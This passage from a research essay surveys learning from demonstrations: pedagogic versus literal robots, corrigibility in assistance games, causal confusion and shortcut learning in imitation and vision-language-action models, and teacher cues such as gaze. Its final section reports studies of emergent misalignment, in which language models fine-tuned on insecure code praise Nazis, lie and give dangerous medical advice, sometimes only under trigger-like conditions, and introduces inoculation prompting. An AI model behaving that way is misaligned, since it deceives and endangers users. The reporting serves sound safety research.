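p × [U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀)] > (1 − p) × [U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁)]

The left side is how much the robot would gain by recognising that a person is teaching it, and the right side is how much it would lose by assuming so when the person is not. The theorem guarantees that neither difference is negative, but it does not establish which is larger. The next table gives two invented sets of payoffs that both satisfy the ranking.

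| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot, teaching person | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Literal robot, teaching person | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Literal robot, acting person | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Pedagogic robot, acting person | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Pedagogic robot is better on average if p exceeds | 57% | 20% |

In game A, the pedagogic robot does better than the literal one by 0.15 if the person is teaching and worse by 0.20 if she is not, so it is the better choice on average only if the probability p that she is teaching exceeds 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57. In game B, it does better by 0.20 if she is teaching and worse by only 0.05 if she is not. Even a cautious designer who wants to limit her possible regret might prefer the pedagogic robot in game B, because the most she could lose by choosing it is 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the literal robot.

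On the lawn, p has to exceed 60% when trampling is 1.2 times as bad as a detour, but only 20% when it is 1.4 times as bad. Both robots act the same way when this ratio is below 1 or above 1.5. Similarly, the choice of reading matters at the sticker box only within a narrow range of costs.

A robot that knows p can include it in Bayes' rule instead of committing to either assumption. After seeing the woman keep to the pavement, it would put the probability that the grass is forbidden at 2/(3 − p), which lies between the literal robot's 2/3 and the pedagogic robot's 1. On average, this robot does at least as well as either of the others. The theorem doesn't contradict this, because it compares only robots that are certain what kind of person they are watching. But the robot needs a good estimate of p and an accurate model of how people teach.

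### The test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the coloured-tile paths that Ho and colleagues had collected from people who were either teaching or just crossing the grid. Each of the three colours could be safe or dangerous, which gave eight possible reward functions. Each robot watched a path and chose the reward function it calculated to be most probable.

The pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were acting than the literal robot was with people who were teaching, as the theorem predicts. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when both watched people who were teaching. That difference was not significant, but it means the pedagogic robot had no clear advantage in the situation it was built for.

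This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes the pedagogic robot has the right model of a teacher. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model, the pedagogic robot did better, as expected. Real teachers must therefore differ from the model, even though its settings came from earlier work on matching human demonstrations.

Some people who were supposed to teach barely did. The teaching model was the better description of only 70.0% of them, whereas the acting model was the better description of 89.7% of the people who were acting. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 30% of the teachers merely acted, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

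They also tried a model in which a person chooses each move as a teacher with probability α and as an actor otherwise. The best α for the group as a whole was 0.5, though it varied widely between individuals. This mixture described the would-be teachers far better than either pure model. In simulation, the pedagogic robot would be right 97% of the time if everyone had an α of 0.5, but 90% of the time with each person's own value.

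Even at 90%, the pedagogic robot would still outperform the literal one, so the fact that people sometimes act without teaching cannot be the whole explanation. Milli and Dragan suspect that people also depart from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal robot handles these better. They consider this a stronger reason to prefer the literal robot than the theorem's two kinds of mistake.

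If a pedagogic robot gains nothing from real teachers and does worse with everyone else, it has no advantage on average, however common teaching is. But this result comes from one task with a small group of people, who believed they were teaching another person. They might teach a robot differently, especially after seeing it make mistakes.

The task may also have favoured the literal robot. Every coloured tile was worth either 0 or −2 points, so when a teacher kept returning to orange tiles, the literal robot could not conclude that they earned points. A robot that considered more reward functions could make that mistake.

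More demonstrations may not help a robot that has the wrong model of its demonstrator. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a demonstrator who behaves as if she wanted something slightly different from her actual goal. The robot learns the wrong goal, and extra demonstrations only make it more certain of that goal. A teacher's detours could have the same effect if they resemble the behaviour of someone with another goal.

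### Why better predictions can lead to worse inferences

Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of teachers, the mixture of teaching and acting. This model predicted people's moves much better, but the robot was no better at working out which colours were safe.

They explain that one model can be better than another at predicting what someone will do but worse at working out what she wants, and they prove this with a small example. The same numbers could describe a robot in a kitchen that sees the first thing each of nine people does and has to guess whether that person wants tea or coffee. Before seeing what a person does, the robot considers both equally likely.

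| Drink and first action | People who did this | Accurate model | Skewed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea: takes a tea bag | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Tea: fills the kettle | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Coffee: fills the kettle | 2 of 6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Coffee: grinds beans | 4 of 6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The accurate model matches what people did exactly, and it makes the nine actions four times as probable as the skewed model does. Both models identify the drink with certainty from a tea bag or coffee beans, so they differ only over the three people who fill the kettle. One of them wants tea and two want coffee. The accurate model gives each person an even chance of wanting either, so the probability it assigns to the right answer for all three is (1/2)³, or 0.125. The skewed model gives coffee a probability of 2/3, so its figure is 1/3 × (2/3)², or about 0.148. It predicts people worse and infers their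 goals better. (Milli and Dragan print the last power as 3, a slip that would reverse the result.)

The skewed model scores better here because two errors offset each other. The robot starts from even odds, although twice as many people want coffee, and the skewed model happens to favour coffee. If the robot started from the correct odds of two to one, the accurate model would score 0.148 and the skewed model 0.128. A robot with a perfect model of people and the right starting odds would gain nothing from a worse model.

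No robot has a perfect model, though, and some errors matter more than others. A model with the wrong walking speed will predict people's movements badly, but a robot can still use it to identify their goals if speed is unrelated to those goals. A model that correctly includes teachers' habit of looping over tiles, but is wrong about which colours they loop over, may predict most of a path and still lead the robot to infer the wrong goal. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models directly to recover people's goals, but this is harder to compute.

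### Artificial teachers and learners

An experiment with two simulated robot arms seems at first to favour the pedagogic learner. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022), one arm demonstrated an arrangement of three coloured blocks, and the other had to infer the goal and learn to achieve it. The demonstrating arm was either a naive teacher, trained only to reach its goals, or a pedagogical teacher, which was also rewarded during training whenever its goal was recognisable from its own movements.

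Suppose the green and red blocks are together, the blue one is further away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. If the teacher moves the blue block to the green one, the learner might think the goal was to have blue next to red. A pedagogical teacher moves the green block to the blue one instead. In a test on situations where this kind of confusion was possible, 9% of the pedagogical teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous, compared with 64% of the naive teacher's.

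The next table multiplies the share of demonstrations whose goal the learner inferred correctly by the share of goals it learned to reach.

| Teacher | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Literal | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Naive | "Pragmatic" | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogical | "Pragmatic" | 0.62 | 0.82 |

A pedagogical teacher paired with a "pragmatic" learner performed best. This learner has no model of the teacher, as Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge, so the result is weaker evidence for expecting teaching than it appears. The learner earns an extra reward when it can recognise its own goals from its own movements. It interprets the teacher's movements using its own way of acting, so this practice also makes it better at recognising the teacher's goals.

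The "pragmatic" learner outscored the literal one by at least as much with the naive teacher (0.52 against 0.15) as with the pedagogical one (0.62 against 0.31). If the benefit came from correctly assuming that the teacher was teaching, it should have disappeared with a teacher that wasn't. The experiment does show that teaching helps a literal learner, whose score with 100 demonstrations doubled when the teacher was pedagogical. With 1,000 demonstrations, the choice of teacher and learner made much less difference.

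### Whether the person can correct the robot

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply to the objection that a pedagogic robot is fragile. They argue that a literal robot can be impossible to correct, because sometimes no action by the person can raise its belief above a certain level.

In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner will add one more. One possible goal, which might be called the wide shape, needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. A person who is merely acting and wants the wide shape has to put her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, she is equally likely to put it at the side or on top.

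Let b be the probability the robot gives to the wide shape beforehand. When the person puts her block at the side, a literal robot raises this to

2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, the robot's probability that she wants the wide shape rises only to 1/3. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its own block on top and spoils the wide shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape. So whenever b is below 1/3, a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it, whatever move she makes. A robot that assumes she is perfectly rational does no better.

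A pedagogic robot treats a block at the side as a request for the wide shape and a block on top as a request for the tall one. The person can then get either shape, and signaling takes no extra effort, because someone who wants the tall shape can just as easily place the top block first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot corrigible, meaning that the person can correct it, and argue that it gives her more control whether or not its model of her is accurate.

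The theorem applies to their argument too. Suppose that b is 0.2 and that people want the wide shape one time in five. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it succeeds 80% of the time, whether or not the person is teaching. The pedagogic robot always succeeds with a person who uses the signals. With someone who is merely acting, it succeeds only 60% of the time, because half of those who want the tall shape put their block at the side and get the wide one. On average, the pedagogic robot is better only if more than half of people are teaching.

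The pedagogic robot still gives people useful control that these averages don't measure. A person who gets the wrong shape from it can work out the signals and get the right one next time. With the literal robot, she might have no way to indicate the shape she wants, even if she understood perfectly how the robot works. This advantage depends on people discovering the convention, and the research had no human participants. The proof that one round of such reasoning is enough also applies only to games in which signalling carries no penalty.

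### Estimating, asking and telling

Recent designs try to avoid a fixed assumption about the person. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026), which concerns how language models judge whether a speaker means to teach, gives the speaker a weight between 0 and 1. At 1 she considers only how much the student will benefit, and at 0 only her own interests, such as saving effort. This weight can represent someone who teaches half-heartedly, as many of the people with the coloured tiles seem to have done. But Milli and Dragan's mixture had a similar weight and did not help their robot, so estimating the weight well may not be enough if the description of teaching is wrong.

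A robot can also ask to be taught, so that it knows when a demonstration is deliberate teaching. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that first collects demonstrations without giving any guidance, then asks the person to pay attention to particular features that these demonstrations left unclear. When it infers the person's reward function, it treats the later demonstrations as strong evidence about the features it asked about and weak evidence about the rest.

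Suppose the robot has asked a person to show how close to the edge of a table a cup may stand. It would then treat the cup's position as deliberate teaching, but would not assume that she carried the cup slowly for a reason. This approach suits real teachers, who may exaggerate only the feature they are teaching, as the pianists did. It depends on people paying attention to what the robot asks about.

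A teacher also needs to know what the robot has already learned. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) studies robots that learn from comparisons, in which a person says which of two examples is better. If the robot picks the comparison, it does not know the answer in advance, so it gains at most one bit of information on average, equivalent to ruling out half of the remaining possibilities. A teacher who knows the answer can pick a comparison that rules out three quarters of them. In simulations, a teacher who knew exactly what the robot believed needed about half as many rounds.

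Much of this depends on the teacher knowing what the robot has already learned. If one family member teaches a household robot where to put the cutlery, and another later teaches it where the mugs go, the first may return and waste time teaching it about the mugs again. In the simulations, the advantage of teaching shrank when four teachers took turns without knowing what the others had taught.

Mirenzi and Admoni's remedy is for the robot to show the teacher a comparison that reveals what it has learned, chosen to correct whatever she is most likely to be wrong about. They tested this with 101 people, who took turns with a simulated second teacher. With these comparisons, the robot ended up closer to the true reward function than when it showed nothing or summarised its beliefs. On a measure of what the participants' own lessons contributed, the comparisons did better than showing nothing,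 but no better than the summary.

These results support Milli and Dragan's 2019 suggestion that robots should become easier to teach instead of making stronger assumptions about teachers. A literal robot may have an advantage here, because a person can more easily predict what it will conclude.

### Learning what people's actions mean

Another approach is to learn from records of how people behave when someone is helping them. For years this was practical only for tiny problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied it to building houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. The assistant did not know which house the person wanted. It learned to predict the design and the person's next actions, and used these predictions to plan its own actions.

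The researchers needed a simulated person to train the assistant with, so they recorded five people building houses, half the time alone and half the time with an experienced player helping. The assistant's model of people therefore came partly from people who knew they had a helper, and nobody had to decide whether those people were teaching.

In simulation, the assistant reduced the number of building actions the person needed from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with its help. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating that expert. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the other misplaced ones. The participant may have been teaching the assistant or just fixing the house, but the assistant's response was useful in either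 case.

Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the model that best predicted people's actions was not the best partner for training an assistant. A model that only imitated people predicted their next action most accurately, but its small errors accumulated, and after 20 minutes it had built only 71% of a house, compared with 95% for real people. A model that combined imitation with planning predicted single actions slightly less well but built 91%, and models of this kind produced the best assistants. As in the tea and coffee example, though for a different reason, the model with the most accurate predictions would have been a poor choice.

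Partners who work together repeatedly can also develop their own conventions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents a pair of learning procedures, one for the person and one for the assistant. Over many rounds, the partners' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The researchers prove that no efficient procedure can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The person changes her strategy only rarely, which gives the assistant time to learn what her actions mean.

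The guarantee applies only if the person follows her part of the procedure and the assistant finds out after every round how much reward they earned. A robot that watches a few demonstrations and then works alone gets no such feedback, so its designer still has to decide how the robot should interpret them.

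## Imitating machines that copy incidental features

Many robots learn from demonstrations without interpreting them. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a program learns to predict the demonstrator's action from her situation, then performs the action it predicts. It can copy incidental features even though it does not estimate what she wanted or whether she was teaching.

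*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a well-known example. Two programs learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the second receives images of the road only. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only the second drives well afterwards. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

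A made-up example shows why a program would learn this. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes five times for 20 frames each. A program that brakes whenever the light is on is wrong only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, so it predicts 99% of the driver's actions. On the road it never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking starts. A program that brakes when it detects pedestrians would stop for them on the road, but if it got 3% of the recorded frames wrong, it would score worse than the first program.

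### Why more information can make imitation worse

In the recordings, the driver decides when to brake, so the light and the braking always go together. Once the program is driving, its own actions determine whether the light comes on. Testing the program on more recordings of the same driver doesn't reveal the problem, because the light and the braking go together in those too.

De Haan and colleagues tested this in five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, controlling a hopping robot and playing three Atari games. They gave some programs the demonstrator's previous action as extra information, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. These programs needed many more demonstrations to match the others' performance, or never matched it. In Pong, the program with the extra information predicted the demonstrator's moves better but played worse.

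They also cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A program given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one without it, but averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. Collisions varied widely, but the program given the path also needed more than twice as many interventions.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that de Haan and colleagues had added the misleading information by hand. In the more common version, which the paper calls the copycat problem, a program that sees several past images can work out the previous action from them and repeat it.

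A robot's memory can mislead it even when the task requires memory. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task in which a robot entered a seven-digit password and had to remember how many buttons it had pressed. Training the robot to predict that number as well made it more accurate on new expert demonstrations, but on its own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and its success rate from 56% to 19%. Experts seldom make mistakes, so their demonstrations contain few examples of what a robot's history looks like after one.

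Mark and colleagues had more success when they gave the robot only a few moments from its past, such as each button press. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, picked out these moments. On real robots, the method raised success rates by 70% over the best alternative, but people first had to specify which events mattered in each task.

### Separating causes from accompaniments

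De Haan and colleagues' remedy starts by training one program to act on any subset of the available features. There are 2ⁿ subsets of n features, so the program receives a random subset each time during training. It can then drive using the road alone, the light alone, or both. The remaining problem is to find out which version is right.

One way to find out which features matter is to let the different versions act and see which features go with the highest total reward. This is like skipping the tap on the sticker box to see whether a sticker still drops. Another way is to ask the expert what she would do in the situations where the versions disagree most. If the light is on and the road is empty, her answer shows whether she was responding to the light.

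In the hill and hopping-robot tasks, trying out the versions identified the correct features and nearly restored normal performance within tens of attempts. Asking the expert also helped, and required far fewer questions than a standard method that asks her about situations the learner encounters. That method needed hundreds of questions for the hill and tens of thousands for the hopping robot. Trying out the versions also helped in all three Atari games, but asking the expert did not work there, perhaps because agreement with an expert doesn't reliably predict a learner's score.

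The method also needs a list of separate features. Performance dropped when de Haan and colleagues scrambled the three numbers describing the car on the hill so that each mixed several features. A camera image doesn't provide such a list, and for the games they had to train another program to produce one.

Testing wrong theories of braking on a car in traffic is dangerous. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, therefore vary only the starting conditions, which requires no rewards or further questions to the expert. In the driving example, some demonstrations might start with the light already on.

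Ignoring a misleading feature can also deprive a robot of useful information. In a simulation in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a four-legged robot crosses a maze with a compass that the wind disturbs. Programs that rely on the compass steer into walls when the wind changes. The causal methods ignore the compass and learn to cross the maze without any direct information about which way the robot is facing.

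### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Recent general-purpose robots have a similar problem on a larger scale. Many use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. These models can rely on something irrelevant that happened to accompany the right action in training, which researchers call shortcut learning.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a robot arm on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position. When they told the robot to do the second task with the camera in the first task's position, it did the first task. It had learned to choose the task from the camera position and ignore the instruction.

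Large collections of robot data encourage this because they combine many smaller sets, each from a laboratory with its own cameras, backgrounds and tasks. For two sets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, Xing and colleagues measure the link between viewpoint and task as

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within the two sets. The measure is 1 if each set has a single task and a single viewpoint. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. But the viewpoint still shows which set a scene belongs to, and so rules out half the tasks. To remove the link completely, the sets have to overlap.

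Creating overlap by adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, worked well on the real arm. In the table, the shortcut score measures how far the robot carried out the task associated with the viewpoint, and success means it did the task it was told to do.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, each from its own viewpoint | 0.6 | 0.2 |
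| Third object added, from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| Artificial images of each task from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Variation helps only if the irrelevant feature varies independently of the task, as the opening actions did with the musical toy. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoints, one model's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

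A robot may ignore instructions because they add little to what it can see. *APT* (2026) shows that if the scene in the training data nearly determines the instruction, a model can predict the demonstrated actions almost as well without the instruction as with it. Training then tends towards the simpler solution, which is to ignore the instruction.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured the extent of this copying in three leading models. They first removed the instructions from familiar simulated tasks, then gave new instructions in familiar scenes.

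| Model | Familiar task, with instruction | Familiar task, no instruction | New task, as instructed | Old task, despite the new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Doing the usual task is a reasonable guess when there is no instruction, but not when the instruction is to do something else. The new tasks may also have been harder, but that doesn't fully explain the failures. In one set of scenes, removing the old task's object doubled the average success rate on the new tasks, from 20% to 40%.

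Models can also learn shortcuts from instructions. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the word "red" could trigger a downward movement, wherever the red object was, because the model had learned to associate the word with that movement.

Fang and colleagues' remedy compares the action a model chooses when given an instruction with the action it would choose without one, and exaggerates the difference. Its stronger form raised π0.5's success on new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced how often it did the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%, though the model still did the old task more often than the new one.

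Another approach is to find the demonstrations responsible. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. It had learned to pull horizontally whenever the background was white, which often made the upper book fall, and it succeeded 44% of the time. Identifying the demonstrations behind this behavior and rebalancing the data raised success to 84%. A method that only compared failed attempts with successful ones appeared to attribute the failures to the upper book.

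Engineers can also train a model to disregard how a scene looks. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) altered the viewpoint, background and image quality of recorded clips and trained a program to give every version of a clip the same description. They then trained their robot to predict such descriptions of what would happen next. When they swapped the viewpoints of two groups of tasks, an ordinary model never succeeded and scored 0.73 for shortcuts, while theirs scored 0.58 for success and 0.05 for shortcuts.

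On a wider set of visual changes, their model succeeded 69.1% of the time, compared with 57.7% for the next best. Most of this advantage came from tests that changed the camera position. In unaltered scenes, their model succeeded 81.6% of the time and the rival 95.3%, so a robot with a fixed camera might do better with the shortcut.

### How far the comparison with overimitation goes

Children who overimitate and programs that learn shortcuts often learn from the same kind of evidence, in which a useless feature accompanies every success. Both rely on that feature less when their examples also include successes without it. In both cases, the copying can continue unnoticed as long as the surroundings stay the same.

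But a child who taps the box before turning the dial still gets her sticker, while the driving program fails to brake when the light is off because it makes the useless feature a condition for braking. The child also copies something a person did on purpose, whereas the brake light and the white background are not actions.

Many older children know that the step they copy is unnecessary, and some skip it when the person who showed it has left. A cloned driving program has no separate belief about what the light does that it could disregard while copying.

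The comparison is weakest on intention. The observer at the sticker box asks why the man tapped, but behavioural cloning includes no such step. Identical recordings of a teacher and of someone merely acting would produce identical programs. Even the automatic process that Lyons and colleagues proposed for children applies only to actions that look purposeful. A program that brakes in response to the light makes no assumption about why the person acted, so its behaviour can't be explained as too much trust in a teacher. It is also neither a literal nor a pedagogic learner, because both start from such an assumption.

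### Using language to mark what matters

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates what the person wants, but its estimate can also rest on the wrong feature. Suppose a person guides a robot arm carrying a mug along a curved path past a laptop. She may want the arm to avoid the laptop, to stay close to her, or to move in curves. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses what she says to narrow down these possibilities.

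Their method gives the instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", to a large language model, which marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. The program that learns the reward function then pays a penalty whenever an irrelevant number affects its score:

penalty = Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

Here mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if not, r(s) is the score for the scene, and r(s⁽ʲ⁾) is the score after a random change to number j. For example, if the person's position is irrelevant, moving her should not change the score.

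The penalty discourages the program from using an irrelevant number but does not forbid it. This matters because the language model makes mistakes. When Hwang and colleagues deleted the unmarked numbers instead, the program could not recover from a wrong mark and performed poorly.

In simulation, a method that treated the instruction as another input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the new method. On a real arm, where two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences, the new method reduced the average loss from choosing a worse path by 44.8%, or by 59.4% if the marks were perfect. The experts knew which preference to demonstrate, so their movements probably matched the instructions better than most people's would.

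When a person gives a vague instruction, such as "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and suggests what the person was avoiding. Unlike behavioural cloning, this relies on inferring intention, because a detour needs a reason, just as the head touch did when the adult's hands were free. The suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. They raised the share of marked numbers that were relevant from 53% to 71%. But the share of relevant numbers that the model marked fell from 91% to 88%, although Hwang and colleagues describe every measure as improved.

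### Whether it is a lesson, and which part

A teacher's signals could help a robot tell whether a demonstration is teaching and which part of it is the lesson. A person who looks at the robot and says "Watch this" shows that they are teaching, but not which part of the demonstration is the lesson.

The conference paper *Which ostensive stimuli can be used for a robot to detect...* considers which ostensive cues, such as gaze and infant-directed speech, a robot could use to detect that someone is teaching it. One detector monitors the person's gaze and whether she moves an object close to the robot. Keller, Schmuck and Lohan (2016), in *Towards a model for automatic action recognition for social robot companions*, used such a system to control iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, while people showed it how to use a salt shaker and stack cups. The robot's behaviour affected how long people spent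 on their demonstrations, so a robot's response to teaching can change the teaching it receives.

Recognizing when someone is teaching can help a machine find what they are teaching. In *Keyword Detection in Human-Robot Tutoring Scenarios*, Dondrup, Lohan and colleagues had a robot learn the names and characteristics of objects from a person's explanations. The robot looked for moments when the person was trying to get its attention, as mothers do with infants, and searched for the important words only in what the person said at those moments.

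Movements can also mark the important parts of a demonstration. Nagai and Rohlfing (2009), in *Computational Analysis of Motionese Toward Scaffolding Robot Action Learning*, filmed 15 parents demonstrating how to stack coloured cups, first to their 8- to 11-month-old infants and then to their spouses. Motionese is the exaggerated way people move when they show things to infants. A computer program with no built-in information about cups or people then identified the parts of each frame that stood out in colour, brightness, edges, flicker or motion.

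With infants, parents often kept still before the first cup and after the last, which made the cups stand out more and let the program detect their initial and final states. These differences fell just short of significance. During the task, parents' faces stood out significantly more with infants, because parents stopped moving their hands to speak or smile just before or after putting a cup in place. These pauses divided the task into steps. Every parent demonstrated to the infant first, so practice may explain some of the difference, but not why parents stopped to smile.

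Some parents also tapped the first cup on the tray before starting. The tap drew attention to the cup and its position but had nothing to do with stacking. A robot would be right to take it as a sign of teaching but wrong to copy it. Nagai and Rohlfing similarly point out that a robot has to notice a parent's smile to find the important moment, but need not smile when it stacks the cups. The models of the sticker box treat a teacher's tap only as a possible step in the procedure, so they leave out the possibility that it is a signal to the learner.

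### Where the teacher looks

Gaze can show which part of a demonstration matters when the movement alone does not show it. Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, asked 20 people wearing eye trackers to put a ladle either to the right of a bowl or to the left of a plate. The bowl and plate were next to each other, so both instructions led to the same spot. A robot that saw only the result could not tell where to put the ladle after somebody moved the plate.

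On average, people looked longer at the object in their instruction. The researchers used this to adjust the robot's initial beliefs, lowering the probability of any reward function that gave more weight to an object the person had looked at less. They then tested the robot on 100 new arrangements of the bowl and plate. With five video demonstrations, using gaze reduced the robot's loss by an average of 67.4% (93% for the bowl and 42% for the plate, where the loss was already small). When people taught by moving the robot's arm themselves, the average reduction was 53.7%.

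These people knew they were teaching a robot, but the method does not depend on that. People also look at the objects they need when they make tea or move blocks for their own purposes. This kind of gaze can therefore help a robot find the relevant object even when nobody is teaching, but it is not evidence of teaching. A robot should treat looking at the learner as a separate signal.

The equipment can also change where people look. People who moved the robot's arm kept glancing at its gripper, and their gaze switched between objects 12 times as often as in the videos. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) found that some devices for recording demonstrations draw people's gaze away from the objects and towards the part of the device they are controlling. Robots trained on this gaze data sometimes did worse than robots trained without gaze data. People were watching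 the gripper to control it, which doesn't help a robot work out where they wanted to put an object.

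## Language models trained on examples with a stated purpose

Language models also learn from demonstrations. In fine-tuning, developers further train a working chat assistant on example conversations, each made up of a prompt and an answer, and the model learns to make that answer more probable after that prompt. This is behavioural cloning with text instead of movements, and language models can pick up incidental features from it just as robots and driving programs do. But a written example can also state why someone wanted the answer, which changes what the model learns.

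### Insecure code for a security class

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the assistant did not warn them about it. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with public weights.

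Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets. The first paired the same requests with secure code. The second kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as showing examples to students in a security course.

| User's request | Assistant's answer | Broadly misaligned afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
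| Ordinary coding task | Insecure code, no warning | Yes |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | No |
| Ordinary coding task | Secure code | No |

In the usual test, a model answers each of eight open questions 100 times, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and other models judge the answers. The size of the effect varies a lot between models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained Olmo-32B on the insecure code, and its average score across several misalignment tests rose by only about 4 percentage points.

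Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational examples are harmless because nobody needs to assume bad intentions to explain them. According to the rational imitation account, infants reason the same way when they explain the head touch by the blanket in the adult's hands. As an invented example, suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant always writes insecure code, and a well-meaning one does so by mistake one time in a hundred. After one insecure answer that nobody requested, the probability of malice is 9%, and after two it is 91%. If the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would write it, so the probability stays at 1 in 1,000 however many examples the reader sees.

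In the example, the user is teaching a class and the assistant does what the user asks. Nothing in the request indicates that anyone is teaching the model, so the stated purpose works like the blanket rather than like eye contact or the announced lesson with the musical toy.

### What the stated purpose leaves behind

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that models trained on the educational examples wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original examples, even when nobody mentioned a class. The stated purpose changed how far the lesson spread, but the models still learned to write the code.

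Stating an educational purpose did not entirely prevent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the educational examples and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they put the same questions inside a request for class materials and said the purpose was legitimate, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. In a similar setting, a model answered a question about gender roles by saying that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the wording alone was not responsible. In GPT-4o, the corresponding rate was only 0.3%.

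GPT-4.1 seems to have learned some of the bad behaviour together with a condition for showing it. If it had learned only that the assistant in the examples meant well, mentioning a class should not have made it misbehave.

Such a condition need not involve a reason. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% for poisonous fish dishes and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to someone bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time for someone bored on a fishing trip. A fishing trip resembles the bad examples but gives nobody a reason to offer harmful advice. In a similar way, a robot arm used the camera position as a cue for which task to do.

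### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Two research groups independently turned this effect into a training method called inoculation prompting. Developers add to the training examples an instruction to produce the behaviour they don't want, and leave the instruction out when people use the model.

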